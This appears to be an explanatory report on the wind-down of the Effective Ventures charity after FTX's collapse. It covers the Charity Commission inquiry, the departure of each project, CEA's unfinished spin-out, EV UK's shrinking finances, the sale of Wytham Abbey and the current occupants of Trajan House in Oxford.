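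The inquiry closed on 22 May 2024, when the Commission published its report. Investigators found that the trustees had acted quickly to protect the charity's money and met their legal duties. The trustees had set the FTX money aside and obtained a defence from the National Crime Agency against money-laundering charges, in case the money proved to be the proceeds of crime. EV UK later returned $4,246,503, about £3.3 million, under a settlement that the Commission had no part in.

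The Commission was more critical of how the charity had handled conflicts of interest. Until October 2022, new trustees did not have to disclose potential conflicts, and neither trustees nor staff had formal training on them. As a result, it was sometimes unclear whether the two trustees with FTX roles were acting for EV or for the FTX Foundation. But investigators found no evidence that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests, or that conflicts over the FTX Foundation's grants had gone unmanaged. Both trustees resigned during the inquiry.

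EV's trustees decided to break up the charity six months before the Commission published its report. The Commission did not order the breakup, and it concluded that the trustees had tried to correct the weaknesses at the earliest opportunity. The only reason the trustees give for the breakup in the accounts is that independent projects would best serve the charity's purposes.

FTX's collapse is still the most likely cause of the wind-down. The decision came a year after the bankruptcy, while the inquiry was still open, and the crisis had shown how one donor's failure could affect the whole charity. The Effective Ventures Foundation spent £1.9 million on professional fees in the year to June 2023, £1.7 million the year after, and about £0.5 million in the year to June 2025. The accounts do not show how much of this was related to FTX rather than to ordinary legal work or the spin-outs.

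EV UK had only three trustees when it made the decision: Claire Zabel, Tasha McCauley and Lincoln Quirk. William MacAskill and Toby Ord had already left the board. Zabel and McCauley had also left by the end of March 2024, so Quirk and two newer trustees had to carry out the plan.

### How the projects left

Projects had left EV before the November decision. The Atlas Fellowship, a programme for high-school students, became independent in the year to June 2023. After the decision, the remaining projects left over about fourteen months.

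| Project | What it does | Date it left EV UK |
|---|---|---|
| Longview | Advises philanthropists on their giving | 1 February 2024 |
| BlueDot Impact | Runs online courses | 29 February 2024 |
| Giving What We Can | Encourages people to pledge part of their income | 31 August 2024 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Researches AI policy | 15 November 2024 |
| Forethought | Studies the transition to superintelligent AI | 28 February 2025 |
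| 80,000 Hours | Gives career advice | 31 March 2025 |
| Non-Trivial | Runs an online fellowship for teenagers | 11 April 2025 |

To spin out of Effective Ventures, Giving What We Can set up charities in Britain and the United States, with a Canadian one to follow. EV UK then gave the new British charity £4.9 million in the year to June 2025. Most of this was probably money that donors had given through Giving What We Can's website for other charities, because EV's fund for those donations fell from £6.3 million to £64,681 over the same year.

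The new organisations kept some personal ties to the old ones. When 80,000 Hours became independent, its new board members included Anna Weldon, who was CEA's chief operating officer and had served on EV's board, and Alex Lawsen of Open Philanthropy.

### CEA and the charity's status in 2026

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) is the only project that had not left by early 2026. In January 2024, it announced in *CEA is spinning out of Effective Ventures* that it would set up its own legal entities and bring its operations in-house.

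CEA also planned to merge with EA Funds, another EV project, which makes grants to small or early-stage projects. The two were meant to leave EV as one organisation, but the spin-out took longer than expected, so they merged inside EV on 1 July 2025.

Zach and Oscar (2026), CEA's chief executive and chief of staff, wrote in their review of 2025 that CEA was "still a project of Effective Ventures". They hoped CEA would leave in early to mid-2026. When a reader asked why CEA would bother to leave a charity that had no other projects left, they replied that EV's structure requires two chief executives, one in Britain and one in the United States, while CEA's new structure would need only one.

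By then much of EV's central staff had also moved to CEA. CEA's operations team grew from 5 people to 16 during 2025, and nine of CEA's new staff that year came from EV's operations team.

No known announcement confirms that CEA has since left. *Effective Ventures Foundation USA Inc*, the American charity's page on a donation website, directs CEA's supporters to a separate page for "centre-for-effective-altruism-inc". This suggests that CEA has its own American entity, but the page still describes the spin-out as under way. An undated footer on CEA's website has also described CEA as an EV project.

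EV UK still existed in February 2026, when it filed its latest accounts. Its Companies House filing history up to that month contains no application to dissolve the company. The Charity Commission's *Charity overview Effective Ventures Foundation* also lists EV UK as a charity with three trustees. But the entry still names Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours as current projects, so it is not a reliable guide to what EV does now.

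The trustees first expected EV UK to wind down "in 2025 or beyond", then in 2026 or beyond. Even then, the company may continue to exist in some form. In *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV*, Zach wrote that EV's final legal status was unclear and that he expected anything left of it to be minimal. In practice, EV UK cannot close until someone else takes over the staff and money it still holds for CEA.

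### A much smaller charity

EV UK's net funds, or what it owned minus what it owed, fell from £43.3 million in June 2024 to £17.8 million a year later. About a third of the fall came from a write-down of Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford that EV had used for conferences. The rest came from the charity spending more than it received.

| | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
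| Income | £31.7 million | £12.1 million |
| Ordinary spending | £35.3 million | £28.9 million |
| Write-down of Wytham Abbey | none | £8.6 million |
| Net funds at the end of the year | £43.3 million | £17.8 million |
| Average number of employees | 109 | 68 |

EV UK's total spending seems to have risen to £37.5 million including the write-down, but fell by 18% excluding it. Even the lower figure includes money that EV gave to departing projects, such as the £4.9 million for Giving What We Can, so it overstates the cost of the charity's own activities.

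Income fell mainly because the projects took their donors with them. The Charity Commission's *Financial history Effective Ventures Foundation* puts EV UK's income at £15.5 million in the year to June 2020, so by 2025 its income was lower than before the move to Trajan House. Income had reached £140.6 million in the year to June 2022, but that figure includes the American charity.

The Effective Ventures Foundation's staff numbers fell, but it made no redundancy or termination payments in the year to June 2025. This suggests that most of the people who left its payroll moved with their projects.

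Only £62,563 of EV's remaining £17.8 million was in free reserves, meaning money with no restrictions or other commitments. CEA's fund held £6.2 million, EA Funds held £4.0 million for grants, and Wytham Abbey accounted for £6.1 million.

EV UK's trustees no longer prepare its accounts on a "going concern" basis, which assumes that an organisation will continue to operate, because accounting rules do not allow this when trustees intend to close a charity. EV UK was not running out of money. The trustees called its finances satisfactory, and its net current assets would have covered about a year of operating costs. The trustees wrote that dropping the assumption had not changed any of the figures. The auditors drew attention to the planned closure but did not qualify their opinion.

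### The sale of Wytham Abbey

EV bought Wytham Abbey in April 2022 as a venue for researchers' meetings and conferences. Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026) reports that Open Philanthropy supported the purchase with £17 million that did not come from cryptocurrency. FTX's collapse therefore did not remove the house's funding, although it did damage EV.

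The project held about 20 workshops and conferences in the year to June 2024. In March 2024 EV decided to close it and put the house up for sale. That summer EV asked for the original purchase price, but its property advisers later recommended a much lower price because the market had weakened. EV sold the house for £6 million in November 2025.

The £8.6 million write-down is the difference between that price and the roughly £14.6 million at which EV had valued the house in its accounts. No cash left the charity when it recorded this loss, so the write-down should be kept apart from ordinary spending. But EV did lose money on the house, because it had put in about £15 million, including later improvements, and got back 40% of it.

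EV also sold Lakeside, a house in Oxford that it had used for accommodation, for about £1.2 million. After these sales it owned no land or buildings, and its only premises were rented offices, including Trajan House.

### Who runs Trajan House

CEA has run Trajan House since August 2025, and Zach and Oscar include the building in CEA's costs from that month. Before that, it was a separate EV project with its own budget. Trajan House and EA Funds together added about $1.3 million to CEA's operating costs in 2025, although neither was part of CEA for the full year.

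CEA and Trajan House were both EV projects, so EV could transfer management of the building from one team to another without changing the tenant or the lease.

However, EV's accounts suggest that the lease was transferred. EV had two offices and transferred two leases around this time. When it transferred the first, before the end of June 2025, it removed improvements costing £276,381 from its books. The remaining improvements had cost £1.89 million, almost exactly what EV had spent on leased property when FHI and GPI moved in, so the first lease was probably for the other office and the second for Trajan House.

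The timing also fits. EV was writing off the cost of its improvements over the life of the lease, and by June 2025 about two months' worth was left. The write-off would therefore finish at the end of August, the month CEA took over. EV may have transferred the lease to one of CEA's new legal entities, but this is an inference, because the trustees named neither the buildings nor the new tenants.

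It is even less clear what happened to the half of the building that the University of Oxford had leased for FHI and GPI. No known public document shows whether the University gave up its lease or who took over the rooms. CEA advertises plenty of free space, but this could be in that half or in rooms that EV's former projects left.

### The present occupants

Forethought and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) are now the building's anchor tenants, according to CEA's post *Trajan House current goals and updates*. The person who manages the building for CEA wrote the post before June 2026 to attract new tenants and visitors. CEA had room for three to five more organisations and wanted to fill it over the following year.

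People from several other groups also have desks there, including staff of 80,000 Hours and Longview, both former EV projects, and of Coefficient Giving, which paid for much of the original office. Others come from the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced technology, and the Oxford AI Safety Initiative. These people use the building as individuals, so their organisations do not necessarily have offices there. Two former tenants, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the statistics website Our World in Data, have moved out.

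Most of the office is private rooms and assigned desks, usually three to seven people to a room. CEA offers longer-term offices to groups of three to twenty or more, and shorter stays to teams that normally work remotely. Everyone can have lunch in a large cafeteria. CEA hopes this will help people from different projects meet, as the building's first planners also hoped.

In the same post, CEA argues that Oxford is still a good place for new and speculative research. It credits Oxford researchers with the concept of existential risk, longtermism and the field of AI governance, and says that the conditions behind this work, which it lists as "academic density, intellectual freedom, and focus over pace", "remain". The post is a sales pitch, and its examples are evidence that Oxford suited this kind of research in the past, but not that Trajan House suits it now.

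CEA does not list any University research institute among the building's current users. Oxford's academics are still nearby, but the people at Trajan House no longer have the formal connection to them that FHI's and GPI's researchers had.

Today's tenants, however, are free of the rules that stopped FHI from hiring. In the eight months before it left EV, Forethought, whose research is closest to that of the old institutes, recruited three people, prepared the paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, and worked on others about how quickly AI progress might accelerate and how countries could govern it together. CEA, the other anchor tenant, mainly runs conferences, supports local groups and makes grants. Trajan House still has a research group, but research is a smaller part of what goes on there than when FHI and GPI shared the building.
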